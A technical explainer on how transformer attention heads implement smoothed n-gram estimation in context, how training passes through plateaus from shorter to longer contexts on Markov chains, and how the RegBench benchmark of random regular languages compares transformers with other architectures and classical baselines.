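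At order 1 the correspondence with another classical formula is exact. Let K₀ be the number of positions the head considers and p₀(m) the fraction of them that hold m. Dividing the top and bottom of the estimate by γ gives

estimated probability of m after u = (N(u, m) + (K₀/γ) p₀(m)) / (N(u) + K₀/γ)

Chen and Goodman credit this form to MacKay and Peto. It adds K₀/γ pseudo-counts to the observed counts and distributes them according to the lower-order estimate instead of evenly. For a fixed γ, the head adds more pseudo-counts as the input grows, which is the same bias on long inputs described earlier.

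### Patterns with gaps

At order 2 and above, the head also differs from Jelinek–Mercer smoothing in which shorter contexts it uses. Jelinek–Mercer shortens a context by dropping its oldest token, so after "a b" it falls back on "b". The head also uses the pattern "a, then any token", which ignores the newest token. At order 3, three patterns keep two of the three tokens, and Jelinek–Mercer uses only the one that keeps the two newest.

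Earlier language models also used contexts with gaps. Goodman's *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (2001) describes skipping models, which can predict a word from the second and third words before it while ignoring the one just before it. He expected such a context to be worse than the usual one by itself but useful in combination with it. *A Generalized Language Model as the Combination of Skipped n-grams* (2014) builds a hierarchy of such models, where a model falls back on shorter ones that each leave out a different word. The n-gram head gets a similar hierarchy from one attention score, because the score is a sum over positions and any subset of them can count as a partial match.

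With unequal weights, the head can come closer to the classical hierarchy. Let γᵣ = exp(βᵣ) − 1. The four patterns at order 2 then have weights of 1, γ₁, γ₂ and γ₁γ₂ per position. If γ₁ is very large, only the two patterns that include the newest token matter. This removes the patterns with gaps, so the head mixes the ordinary estimates of orders 1 and 2, while β₂ still controls how much the older token counts.

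### How close it comes to Katz back-off

D'Angelo and colleagues also describe the head as a soft version of Katz back-off, with Katz's rule as the limit for very large weights. In that limit, only the positions with the highest score affect the prediction. If the full context has occurred before, the head counts the tokens that followed it. If not, the head uses the best partial matches, without a separate instruction to back off.

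The resemblance is loose, because Katz's method decides separately for each continuation whether to back off to a shorter context. In the example, "a b" has occurred, but b has never followed it. Katz's method would take some probability from a and c and give it to b. Since b has never followed a single b either, the amount would depend on the overall frequency of b. The hard-matching head gives b zero probability, because exact matches exist and b followed none of them. When there are no exact matches, a head with equal weights also differs from Katz's method because it uses every pattern with k − 1 agreements, including those with gaps.

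Classical results favour the soft version of the head over the hard one. Goodman reports from earlier work with Chen that methods which use shorter contexts only for unseen sequences do badly when a sequence has occurred once or twice, because they rely on an unreliable count and ignore the shorter contexts. Methods that always combine estimates from longer and shorter contexts usually do better. Most counts of longer contexts within a single input are this low.

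### Partial matches as pseudo-counts

The mixture can also take the form of a count estimate with something added. Dividing its top and bottom by γᵏ and separating the exact matches gives

estimated probability of m = (N(u, m) + α̃(m)) / (N(u) + sum of α̃(m′) over all tokens m′)

α̃(m) = sum of γ^(|R| − k) K(R, m) over all R smaller than the full window

The last sum must leave out the full window, as it does in the appendix to D'Angelo and colleagues' paper. The equation in the main text, read literally, includes the full window, which would count every exact match twice and change the probability of a in the example from 15/29 to 19/37. With the correct sum, the pseudo-counts are 2.75 for a, 1.75 for c and 0.75 for b, a total of 5.25 compared with two exact matches.

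Unlike the constant in add-α smoothing, these pseudo-counts depend on the input. They can nevertheless imitate it. Partial matches come from many different contexts, and if these contexts are unrelated, their continuations roughly even out. D'Angelo and colleagues therefore looked for the β at which the average pseudo-count equals α, and obtained

β ≈ ln(1 + S / ((1 + αS^(k+1) / (T − k − 1))^(1/k) − 1))

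For a vocabulary of five tokens, order 2 and α = 1, this gives β ≈ 2.0 on an input of 64 tokens and β ≈ 4.4 on one of 1,024. The weights must grow with the input length for the bias to disappear. The formula assumes that all contexts are equally common and that different positions are independent, which D'Angelo and colleagues call a coarse approximation above order 1.

### Pseudo-counts from the beginning-of-sequence token

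Softmax attention weights always sum to 1. If there is a single exact match and the head matches strictly, the token that followed it gets a probability of 1 from one observation. Many models place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the first real token, and attention to it can take up part of the weight.

D'Angelo and colleagues represent the BOS token by a vector with 1/S in every coordinate, where an ordinary token has a single 1. When the head copies this vector, it therefore adds the same amount to the probability of every token. The vector also has the same dot product with every possible query token, so its score does not depend on the end of the input. A positional term then sets this score to any chosen value κ, and the full estimate becomes

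estimated probability of m = (exp(κ)/S + sum over R of exp(β(R)) N(R, m)) / (exp(κ) + sum over R of exp(β(R)) N(R))

An exact match has weight exp(kβ). Suppose the BOS token's weight, exp(κ), is αS times as large. As β grows, the partial matches vanish from the formula, leaving (N(u, m) + α) / (N(u) + αS), which is add-α smoothing.

In the example there are three tokens. With α = 1, the BOS token weighs as much as three exact matches and divides this weight equally among a, b and c. Together with the two real matches, this gives a and c a probability of 2/5 each and b a probability of 1/5. One head can also combine both kinds of smoothing:

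| Setting of the head | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard matching | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Soft matching, β = ln 3 | 15/29 | 3/29 | 11/29 |
| Hard matching, BOS token with α = 1 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| Soft matching, β = ln 3, BOS token worth three exact matches | 24/56 | 12/56 | 20/56 |

The BOS token also solves the problem of length by letting the head smooth strongly on short inputs and weakly on long ones, with no change to the head's weights. The token always gets as much attention as αS exact matches would, so its share falls as the number of real matches grows. In the example it takes 60% of the attention, but with 20 exact matches it would take only 13%.

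This construction works only for predictions at one fixed length, because it locates the BOS token by its distance of T − 1 from the last position. A language model predicts at every position, so it has to identify the BOS token in some other way, for instance by its content.

The construction also differs from an ordinary transformer in that it reads the head's output directly as probabilities, whereas a language model passes its final vector through one more softmax. *Spatial Induction Heads* notes that this extra softmax keeps the most likely outcome the same but generally distorts the distribution. For example, it would turn probabilities of 15/29, 11/29 and 3/29 into about 0.39, 0.34 and 0.26. To output the right probabilities, the layers after the head must convert its estimate into approximate logarithms before the final softmax.

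The model learns how much to smooth, so the amount of smoothing should suit the training data. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) report results consistent with this in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*. They trained two-layer models with one head per layer on order-1 chains with 30 tokens and α = 0.1. The models predicted new chains of the same kind very well, but their error rose considerably on chains with larger α.

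For α = 0.1, the optimal predictor adds three pseudo-counts to each context. For α = 1 it adds 30, nearly as many as the 33 times an average token occurs in a sequence of 1,000 tokens, so a model that still added three would be too confident. Chains with a larger α also differ from the training chains in other ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of the smoothing constant. Larger models that represented the tokens by new random vectors in each sequence did slightly worse near the training value of α but deteriorated less beyond it.

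### What trained models do

D'Angelo and colleagues tested the theory on order-2 chains with five tokens, drawn from two priors. Under the independent prior, the distribution after each context is a separate Dirichlet draw with α = 1, so the distribution after "a b" provides no information about the one after "c b". Under the hierarchical prior, contexts that end in the same token are related. The process first draws a base distribution, then an order-1 distribution for each token that varies around the base, and finally an order-2 distribution for each pair that varies around the order-1 distribution for the pair's newest token. The distributions after "a b" and "c b" therefore vary around the same distribution for "b".

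D'Angelo and colleagues set the strength of this relationship to 5. If a predictor had access to the distribution for "b", its best estimate after "a b" would add five pseudo-counts to the observed counts, divided in proportion to that distribution. In practice, it has to estimate that distribution from the same input, and the optimal prediction has no simple formula.

They compared three kinds of two-layer model:

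- In the constructed model, they set all the weights by hand except the match weights β, which they either trained or computed from the formula for β.
- The trained disentangled model has the same simplified architecture, without feed-forward networks, but its weights come from training.
- The standard transformer has vectors of 64 numbers, learned token embeddings, layer normalisation and a feed-forward network.

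Training lasted a million steps, with 32 sequences per step. D'Angelo and colleagues evaluated the predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens m of p(m) log(p(m)/q(m)), where p is the true distribution and q the prediction. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and rises when q gives too little probability to tokens that can occur.

Even the best predictor cannot bring this divergence close to 0 on short inputs. Under the independent prior, the best prediction for a context that has not occurred yet is the uniform distribution, whose expected divergence is 0.33 in natural-log units. An average context occurs only about 2.5 times in a 64-token input, and after two occurrences the expected divergence is still about 0.24.

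| Prior | BOS token | Where the trained n-gram head attends | Divergence of the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | no | exact and partial matches | approaches the optimum |
| Independent | yes | exact matches and the BOS token | close to the optimum |
| Hierarchical | yes | exact and partial matches | below every add-α baseline |

With β fixed at 100 and no BOS token, the constructed model behaved like the count estimate and had a high divergence on short sequences. The divergence of a pure count estimate is infinite whenever a possible token has a count of zero, so the exact value reported depends on how the computation handles zeros. With β set by the formula, the constructed model came close to the optimum, and the trained models converged to much the same solution. With a BOS token, even β = 100 worked almost as well as the optimal predictor.

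For the hierarchical prior, the researchers trained models at nine lengths from 32 to 1,024 tokens. All three kinds performed almost equally well and clearly better than add-α smoothing with any of the constants tested. The constructed model had only two trainable numbers, β₁ and β₂. Since it matched the fully trained transformers, soft matching seems to account for nearly all of what they learned about this task. Add-α smoothing is a weak baseline, though, because it ignores the relationship between contexts. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) compares transformers with a stronger baseline, the Bayesian prediction obtained by averaging over the stated prior.

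The attention patterns support the same explanation. In the first layer, one head copied the token one step back and another copied the token two steps back. In the second layer, the trained disentangled model's weight matrix had the predicted form, with large entries only for comparisons of the same token at corresponding places. When a BOS token was available, heads trained under the independent prior, where partial matches are irrelevant, attended to exact matches and the BOS token. Heads trained under the hierarchical prior also gave weight to partial matches, even though they could have used the BOS token instead. The models had therefore adapted their smoothing to the data rather than failed to make their attention sharp enough.

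Two features of the set-up made the predicted solution easier to find. In the disentangled model trained without a BOS token, the first layer started with working copying heads, so their presence at the end does not show that training discovers them. The BOS token had a fixed uniform vector, so the models only had to learn how much attention to give it.

### The weight on each place

Under the hierarchical prior, the trained weight was larger for the newest token than for the older one. In the worked example, this would give position 6, which follows "c b", more influence than position 10, which follows "a c". D'Angelo and colleagues attribute this to how they generated the data. Contexts that share their newest token vary around the same order-1 distribution, while contexts that share only their older token generally do not, so a match on the newest token is better evidence about what comes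 next.

A head that matches blended windows would score partial matches quite differently. The oldest token has the largest share of a blend, so the query "A B" is far more similar to "A A", which matches only the older token, than to "B B", which matches only the newest. "B B" even scores below "B A", which matches in neither position. Such a head can still identify exact matches, but at moderate attention weights it would attend more to the less useful partial matches. Constructions that are equivalent for counting can therefore differ considerably in how they smooth.

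D'Angelo and colleagues do not prove that the larger weight on the newest token is optimal. Which weights minimise the expected loss is an open question for both priors. The formula for β is an approximation for the independent prior only.

A symmetry proof limits how the n-gram head can compare tokens. No token has a special role in either prior, so renaming the tokens leaves the distribution of the training sequences unchanged. If the initial weights also treat all tokens alike and training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, the weights keep this symmetry. With the copying heads in place, the n-gram head can then test only whether two tokens are equal and cannot learn that some pairs of different tokens are alike. The symmetry does not determine which positions the head compares, so it would also allow the head to compare the newest token of one window with the oldest of another.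 The proof does not explain why the trained models did not do this.

Natural language lacks this symmetry. In describing classical models that group similar words, Goodman points out that "party on Monday" and "party on Wednesday" suggest that "party on Tuesday" is also likely. A head in a language model could learn to treat such words as partial matches, which would be a form of smoothing that the estimator of D'Angelo and colleagues does not include. Their proofs cover two-layer disentangled models on artificial sequences, and their experiments use only five tokens, order 2 and a loss on the final prediction. The general idea may extend further, since Akyürek and colleagues found that smoothed n-gram models approximate transformers' predictions on random regular languages well. However, the weights a head uses in a large model on ordinary text remain unknown.

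## How training moves from shorter to longer contexts

A transformer that ends up with an n-gram head of order 2 usually spends much of its training predicting from shorter contexts. It first learns to use overall token frequencies, then order-1 counts, and then order-2 counts. The loss stays almost level during each stage and drops abruptly between stages.

### Plateaus and sudden drops

Edelman and colleagues observed this progression in small two-layer, attention-only models trained on 100-token sequences from order-1 chains. Throughout training, they measured how far the model's output was from three predictors: the uniform distribution, the order-0 estimate (how often each token has appeared so far) and the order-1 estimate. The output started out uniform, but the loss soon dropped as the output came close to the order-0 estimate. After a long period of slight improvement, the loss dropped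 again and the output switched to the order-1 estimate. All ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, although the second drop came at different times. In a one-layer model, the second drop never happened.

The attention patterns changed as well. Both layers began with uniform attention. By the end, they showed the pattern of an ordinary induction head.

Longer contexts add more stages. On order-2 chains, models with three heads per layer began with uniform predictions, moved through order-0 and order-1 predictions to order-2 predictions, and finished close to the optimum. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) reports the same pattern at order 3, where the plateaus in the test loss matched the losses of the lower-order count estimates.

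### Does the simpler solution cause the delay?

The order-0 estimate might be a necessary step towards the order-1 estimate, or it might only slow the model's learning. Edelman and colleagues tested this by changing the training chains. A chain with two tokens, A and B, is defined by the probability a that A follows A and the probability b that A follows B. If b = a, the next token does not depend on the current one, so no predictor can beat the order-0 estimate. If b = 1 − a, both tokens are equally common in the long run, so their frequencies don't help predict the next token.

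They trained models on a range of distributions between these extremes and tested them all on the original chains, where a and b are independent. The models learned fastest, and without a long plateau, when token frequencies in their training chains were uninformative, so the order-0 stage is not necessary.

Its share of the delay is harder to determine, because the change also strengthens the order-1 signal. The average difference between a and b is 1/3 when they are independent but 1/2 when b = 1 − a, so the current token matters more in the modified chains.

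A simplified model without a softmax suggests how the delay arises. It has a weight v(d) for each distance d and a table W that says how strongly any two tokens match:

score(i, j) = sum over d of v(d) × W(x(i), x(j − d))

The order-1 estimate needs all the distance weight at d = 1 and a table that is 1 for identical tokens and 0 otherwise. Training starts with all entries of v equal and all entries of W equal. While all tokens match equally well, the gradient of v contains no information about which distance is useful. The first gradient step mostly raises the weight on distance 0, the token at position j itself, which together with a nearly uniform table gives the order-0 estimate. But this step also raises the table entries for identical tokens more than the others, and in the second step the weight on distance 1 increases most. On chains with b = 1 − a, the strong initial pull towards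 distance 0 disappears.

The calculation also predicts that the weights for distances 3, 5 and so on should grow a little, although only distance 1 is useful in the final solution. In a chain that tends to alternate, the tokens one and three steps after an A are usually B, but the token two steps after is usually A. In a chain that tends to repeat, all three are usually A. Looking back an odd number of tokens therefore helps in both kinds of chain, while looking back an even number helps in one and hurts in the other. Edelman and colleagues also found this growth at odd distances in the transformers, shortly before the second drop. But the simplified model spent little or no time at the order-0 solution, so it explains the sequence in which the parts form better than it explains the length of the plateau.

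### Why the gradient nearly vanishes

Varre and colleagues explain the plateaus by the shape of the loss, for any context order and vocabulary size. If q is the model's prediction and p the true distribution, the gradient with respect to one parameter is

average over chains and sequences of: sum over m of (q(m) − p(m)) × derivative of log q(m)

An error therefore affects a parameter only if changing that parameter would alter the prediction in the cases where the error occurs.

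Suppose that in an order-2 chain, A follows "A B" with probability 0.8 and "B B" with probability 0.2, and that the two contexts are equally common. A model that uses only the last token predicts A with probability 0.5 after every B, which is 0.3 too low in half the cases and 0.3 too high in the other half. A small parameter change that shifts all predictions after B equally improves one half as much as it worsens the other, so the model can improve only by treating "A B" and "B B" differently.

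Moving to a longer context requires two parts of the model to change together. Varre and colleagues use the side-by-side design, with one copying head for each distance. They turn it into a shorter-context estimator by zeroing the value matrices of the heads that copy the older tokens, along with the n-gram head's weights for comparing those tokens. The attention score depends on the product of what a copying head writes and the comparison weight for its slot, so while either is zero, changing the other has no effect. Raising both from 0 to 0.01 changes the product by only 0.0001. As each part grows, it makes the other more useful, which helps explain why the loss drops suddenly after a long wait.

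The theorem bounds the size of the gradient at these settings. If c is the scale of the attention weights and T the input length, the bound is of the order of

√c × (mean squared error of the shorter-context estimate) + T √c exp(−c)

The error in the first term is the difference between the estimated and true probabilities given the shorter context, and it arises because the number of counts is limited. The second term comes from attention to positions that do not match. Varre and colleagues write that the first term falls exponentially with T, but the mean squared error of a count estimate normally falls only as 1/T. The conclusion still holds, because if c grows in proportion to T, the first term shrinks as 1/√T and the second much faster.

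The theorem identifies points where training would slow down, but does not prove that training reaches them or predict how long it stays there. Under further assumptions, estimators that match only an older token are also nearly stationary. With independently drawn distributions, the older token is as informative as the newest, so the theorem does not explain why models usually learn to match the newest token first.

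In the experiments, the model had two first-layer heads and learned order-2 chains over a vocabulary of five tokens. Both heads first spread their attention evenly over all preceding tokens. On the next plateau both attended to the previous token, and finally one of them switched to the token two steps back. The theory allows this intermediate solution, in which the two heads are copies of each other, as well as one with an active head and an inactive head. The sequences were only 32 tokens long, so each of the 25 possible contexts occurred about 1.2 times on average. This shows that plateaus appear even far from the long-input limit that the theorem assumes. Varre and colleagues say it is unclear which estimator transformers compute on short inputs, even at the end of training. The soft matching that D'Angelo and colleagues describe is one candidate.

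### What ends a plateau

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) calculated how much gradient remains at the order-0 plateau on order-1 chains. They used the symmetry between tokens to reduce a two-layer attention-only transformer to a few parameters, of which two dominate. The parameter δ measures how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token, and β measures how strongly the second layer attends to matches.

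A simple approximation of the loss near the plateau contains only the product βδ, which would let training leave with both parameters positive or both negative. Only the positive direction leads to an induction head. Two weak effects push training that way:

- In random chains, the next token is slightly more likely than average to equal the token before the current one. Attending to the previous token therefore helps a little even without any matching, and δ grows at a rate proportional to 1/T.
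- At the plateau, the first layer averages over all the tokens so far. At a position right after an occurrence of the current token, that token is slightly over-represented in the average. Matching against the average therefore helps a little, and β grows at a rate proportional to (log T)/T.

Once both parameters are large enough, the exponential in the softmax sharpens the attention quickly and the loss drops.

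Both pushes weaken as the input grows, so longer sequences should produce longer plateaus. If the model predicts at every position, the waiting time should be proportional to T/(log T)². Going from 256 to 1,024 tokens would then make the plateau about 2.6 times as long. Gibson and colleagues also tested replacing the second-to-last token with a newly drawn random one, which removed the first push. As predicted, δ then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly. The waiting-time formula held with plain gradient descent and relative position terms, but not with more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings. Edelman and colleagues and Varre and colleagues both used the Adam family of optimisers, so the formula may not predict the length of their plateaus.

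### Which preceding tokens the model selects

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, prove a result about training for chains whose next token depends on several earlier tokens, which need not be the most recent. Their network has one copying head for each distance in a window. A feed-forward network then weighs every set R of distances up to a certain size, and the score of position j is

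score(j) = sum of p(R) over all sets R at which the two windows agree

The shares p(R) add up to 1. Here a set contributes only if all its tokens match, whereas in the score that D'Angelo and colleagues analyse, each matching token adds its own weight. Training therefore has to determine which set gets the largest share.

The winning set maximises a modified form of mutual information. When all windows are equally common and there are S possible tokens, the criterion is

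I(R) / S^|R|

where |R| is the number of tokens in the set. I(R) measures how much these tokens reveal about the next one. It is the average of the sum over m of p(m given R)² / p(m), minus 1, and equals 0 if they reveal nothing.

Each extra token must therefore multiply the information by more than S to be worth including. Suppose there are five tokens (S = 5), the newest token alone gives I = 0.2, and the two newest together give I = 0.6. The criterion is then 0.2/5 = 0.04 for one token and 0.6/25 = 0.024 for two. The network selects only the newest token, although the two together are three times as informative.

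The penalty arises because attention is almost uniform at the start. A two-token context matches about one position in 25, compared with one in five for a single token, so it can shift the average prediction less. The criterion does not depend on input length. The two-token estimate would be better on a long enough input, but the proof fixes the selection before attention sharpens. In ordinary training, the selection could still change later.

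Chen and colleagues show that the selected set never contains all the relevant tokens plus unnecessary ones. The set is exactly right if only one earlier token matters, or if the windows are uniformly distributed and the network considers only sets of the correct size. Otherwise, it may omit a relevant token or include one that is informative but that the next token does not directly depend on.

The selection proceeds at an exponential rate. The copying heads for the chosen distances then sharpen at a polynomial rate, and finally the n-gram head's match strength grows at a logarithmic rate. The final network differs from the corresponding count estimate by at most the order of T^(−1/8), where T is the input length, so the input must become 100 million times longer for this bound to fall tenfold.

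These stages concern different parts of the network, not successive context orders. Varre and colleagues point out that each copying head in this proof starts with a bias towards its own distance, which removes the plateaus that occur when the heads must first separate. The proof also trains one part at a time, starts with almost no match strength and follows the exact gradient. It assumes that every transition has at least a fixed minimum probability, which the usual Dirichlet draws do not guarantee. Chen and colleagues report similar convergence in experiments that trained all the parts together.

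*What One Cannot, Two Can* proves an order-1 convergence theorem for a different simplified transformer. Training adjusts the position scores first and then a single match strength, while the feed-forward network already gives the correct output. The excess loss then falls as a power of the input length, up to a logarithmic factor.

| Proof | Context | What training adjusts | Main departures from ordinary training |
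|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | order 1, two tokens | distance weights and match table | no softmax; two gradient steps, the second on specially chosen chains |
| Chen and colleagues | any set within a window | set weights, distance weights, match strength | one part at a time; heads start at different distances |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | order 1 | distance weights, match strength | one part at a time; feed-forward network already optimal |

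### Counting or memorising

All these results assume that every training sequence comes from a new chain. If training uses a fixed set of K chains, a network can instead store their transition probabilities and use the input only to identify which chain produced it. This strategy gives good predictions from fewer tokens but fails on chains outside the set.

Gibson and colleagues varied K for two-layer transformers with feed-forward networks, using order-1 chains with 10 tokens. The models learned the order-0 estimate first at almost every K, and then their paths diverged:

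| Number of training chains | After the order-0 stage |
|---|---|
| below about 94 | the model memorises the chains and forms no induction head |
| about 94 to 7,000 | an induction head forms, but memorisation eventually replaces it |
| above about 7,000 | an induction head forms and probably remains |

The memorising models also had a previous-token head. Their first feed-forward network encoded each pair of neighbouring tokens, and their second attention layer averaged these codes over the whole sequence instead of looking for matches. The last feed-forward network used this average, called a task vector, to retrieve the stored probabilities for the current token. When the researchers replaced the task vector from one chain with one from another, the model predicted according to the second chain.

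The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. Memorising takes longer as the number of chains grows, but the time needed to form an induction head barely changes. The circuit that predicts better early on gets more influence over the output and therefore more of the gradient, which slows the other circuit's development. At K = 94, some runs formed an induction head early and others formed none within 50,000 training steps, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

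Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing the growth of previous-token attention roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the last feed-forward network the identity of the current chain raised it about tenfold. The value of 94 is therefore specific to this set-up.

The upper threshold seems to reflect how many chains the network can store and retrieve. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated the threshold from the time models took to start memorising, which rose steeply as K increased. They also extrapolated it from the share of chains that models memorised, which gave about 5,000. In a reduced model of the memorising circuit, the limit depended mainly on the size of the task vector and the depth of the last feed-forward network.

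A model can predict new chains well without an induction head, because a task vector can hold the transition statistics themselves. Storing them takes about 100 numbers for 10 tokens, more than the 64 in the main experiments. Gibson and colleagues ruled out an induction head by forcing the second layer to attend uniformly, and transformers with vectors of about 100 numbers still learned to predict new chains from order-1 statistics.

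## Learning random regular languages in context

For Markov chains of order k, a model needs only a head that matches the last k tokens. Akyürek and colleagues wanted a test where such a head would not be guaranteed to suffice. In their task, in-context language learning, a model reads several strings from an unfamiliar formal language (a set of strings over a fixed alphabet) and predicts further strings from it, symbol by symbol. They use regular languages, the kind that a finite automaton can define.

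### Automata and their hidden states

A deterministic finite automaton has an alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states and a transition function, which gives the next state for each state and symbol. The automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and the string belongs to the automaton's language if the automaton ends in an accepting state.

A probabilistic finite automaton generates strings. At each step it picks one of the transitions out of the current state at random, emits the symbol attached to it and moves to the next state. The following automaton starts in state 1:

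| State | Legal symbols and where they lead | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a → 2, b → 3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | b → 1 | 1 |
| 3 | a → 2, c → 1 | 1/2 |

One string that it can generate is a b b c b a b:

| Symbol | (start) | a | b | b | c | b | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State afterwards | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Legal next symbols | a, b | b | a, b | a, c | a, b | a, c | b | a, b |

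Five of the seven symbols were choices between two options, so this string has a probability of 1/32 among all strings of seven symbols.

A learner sees only the symbols, not the states. After a b, the automaton may be in state 1, where a or b can follow, or in state 3, where a or c can follow. In long strings, b leads to state 1 in 60% of cases. The best order-1 prediction after b is therefore 50% for a, 30% for b and 20% for c, which always gives some probability to an illegal symbol. Two symbols of context (order 2) are enough to identify the state for this automaton, because "a b" always ends in state 1, while "b b" and "c b" always end in state 3.

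For the next automaton, which also starts in state 1, no fixed order is enough:

| State | Legal symbols and where they lead | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a → 2 | 1 |
| 2 | a → 3, b → 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | a → 2, c → 1 | 1/2 |

Both b and c lead back to state 1. From there, an odd number of a's leads to state 2, which allows b but not c, and an even number leads to state 3, which allows c but not b. If the last k symbols are all a's, they don't show where the run began, so they don't determine the state, however large k is. But such cases quickly become rare as k grows. In long strings, the last two symbols are both a at a third of positions, and the last six are all a at about 2%.

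### How RegBench generates its problems

Akyürek and colleagues built their benchmark, RegBench, from random automata of this kind. They draw all the numbers below uniformly from the stated ranges:

1. Choose 4 to 12 states and add a start state.
2. Choose an alphabet of 4 to 18 symbols from a shared set of 18.
3. Give each state 1 to 4 outgoing edges. Edges from the same state carry different symbols and lead to different states, and no edge leads back to the state it came from.
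4. Minimise the automaton by merging states that allow exactly the same continuations.
5. Give all the edges out of a state the same probability.
6. Generate 10 to 20 strings of 1 to 50 symbols each, and join them with a separator to form one problem.

A problem contains 382 symbols on average. Each problem comes from a different automaton, and the automata in the test set do not appear in training. A training set of 2,500 problems therefore contains 2,500 languages, and as in the in-context Markov task, memorising them does not help with new ones.

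The released code seems to use slightly narrower ranges. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) reused it in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* and report one to three outgoing edges per state and 10 to 19 strings of 1 to 49 symbols. In some automata, not every state can have the published maximum of four edges. If there are four states besides the start state, each of those four can lead to only three others.

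### Why recall is not enough

Before RegBench, researchers often compared architectures on associative recall. The input is a list of key-value pairs followed by a key that has already appeared, and the model must supply the matching value. An ordinary induction head can do this. Akyürek and colleagues point out that associative recall is a special case of in-context language learning in which every string is a key followed by its value, and the key fully determines the value.

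RegBench requires more of the model. Up to four symbols can follow a given state, so the model must combine several earlier occurrences of each state of the automaton to estimate the distribution of next symbols. The string it is predicting is usually new as a whole, so it must also, as Akyürek and colleagues put it, recombine fragments of the examples. And it has to work out from the symbols which earlier positions are relevant, because the input doesn't show the states.

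A learner that identified the automaton's states could pool all the visits to a state, whereas an n-gram model keeps separate counts for each context that leads there. A rough calculation shows how much this pooling would help. An automaton with 8 states and 2.5 edges per state, the averages of the published ranges, has 20 edges and about 50 two-edge paths. In a problem of 382 symbols, it visits each state nearly 50 times on average, but takes each two-edge path only about 8 times.

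However, short contexts reveal a lot in this benchmark. The average alphabet has 11 symbols, so a symbol labels only about two of the 20 edges, and the last one or two symbols are often enough to identify the state. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (2019) similarly found n-gram models to be strong competitors on many regular languages, because local patterns often describe such languages well. RegBench is therefore useful for finding n-gram heads, but poorly suited to testing whether a transformer can infer a state that depends on the distant past.

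### Two ways to score a prediction

Akyürek and colleagues compare each prediction with the true distribution, which they can compute exactly because the symbols since the start of the current string determine the state. Their first measure, accuracy, is the share of positions at which the model's most probable symbol is legal. The symbol need not be the one that actually comes next. The other measure is the total variation distance, averaged over positions:

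distance at one position = 1/2 × sum over symbols x of |predicted probability of x − true probability of x|

Suppose that a and c are legal and equally likely, and that a model gives 70% to a, 10% to b and 20% to c. The distance is half of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3, which is 0.3. Accuracy counts the prediction as correct, because a is legal. It would also count a prediction of 100% for a as correct, although the distance would be 0.5, or 0.75 if there were four equally likely legal symbols. A model can therefore get perfect accuracy by predicting one legal symbol for each state, yet *ZeroS* (2026), which introduces a new form of linear attention, treats accuracy as a direct measure of how faithfully a model has captured the structure of a language.

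According to Kapl and colleagues, the released code computes the total variation distance even at positions where a string ends and a separator follows, although the reference distribution gives the separator no probability. A model that correctly expects a string to end would therefore score worse. Kapl and colleagues leave the separators out of the training loss, which removes the incentive to predict them.

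### Two classical baselines

The ideal predictor would weigh every possible language by how well it explains the input so far:

probability of x = sum over languages L of P(L given the input) × P(x given L and the current string)

Akyürek and colleagues know of no efficient way to compute this sum for RegBench, so they use two classical methods that learn only from the current problem.

One is an n-gram model at context orders 1 and 2, which backs off to shorter contexts for unseen symbols, as Katz's method does. To reserve some probability for those symbols, Akyürek and colleagues add a padding character to each string and redistribute the padding's share of the counts. If a context has been followed three times by a and once by padding, a gets a probability of 3/4. The remaining 1/4 is split among the other symbols in proportion to their estimates from the next shorter context. This worked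 slightly better than adding one to every count.

The other baseline tries to recover the automaton itself by fitting a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes at random and emits a symbol at each step. The Baum–Welch algorithm starts with guesses for the transition and emission probabilities. It then computes how likely each hidden state is at each position, given the strings, and uses the resulting expected counts to re-estimate the probabilities. After repeating these two steps, it makes the prediction with a final pass over the current string.

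In RegBench, symbols label the automaton's edges rather than its states, so each state of the hidden Markov model represents a pair of automaton states. The automata have up to 12 states, so the model needs 144. Akyürek and colleagues rule out transitions that are impossible in any RegBench automaton and fix the start state, which improved accuracy considerably. More than 1,400 possible transitions must still be estimated from a few hundred symbols. Poor predictions from this baseline are therefore weak evidence about how useful it would be to know the true automaton.

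Neural networks have an advantage over both baselines because they can learn during training what all the languages have in common. For example, the legal symbols at a state are always equally likely. If a context has been followed three times by a and once by b, the count estimates are 3/4 and 1/4, but if these are the only legal symbols, the true probabilities are 1/2 each. A trained network could learn to even out the counts, so beating the n-gram baseline does not by itself show that the network uses anything other than n-gram statistics.

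### Ten architectures compared

Akyürek and colleagues trained ten kinds of network on between 150 and 40,000 problems. A standard transformer keeps a separate key and value for every earlier token. The others either compress the past into a state of fixed size or combine earlier positions by fixed rules that depend largely on distance:

| Family | Architectures |
|---|---|
| Softmax attention | transformer |
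| Linear attention, which drops the softmax and can run as a recurrent network | Linear Transformer, RetNet |
| Recurrent | LSTM, RWKV, GLA, Mamba |
| Convolutional form | S4, H3, Hyena |

S4, H3 and Mamba are also called state-space models. For each architecture, the researchers searched over widths from 64 to 1,024, depths from 1 to 12 layers and several training settings, and chose the combination that performed best on separate validation problems. The comparison is therefore between tuned models, which may have different numbers of parameters.

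The transformers did best on both measures and at every size of training set. Most of the other architectures did worse than the n-gram and Baum–Welch baselines unless they had a very large number of training problems. At 2,500 problems, Akyürek and colleagues report exact figures for three models:

| Model | Total variation distance (lower is better) | Accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
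| Transformer | 0.203 | 0.926 |
| RetNet | 0.392 | 0.800 |
| GLA | 0.624 | 0.526 |

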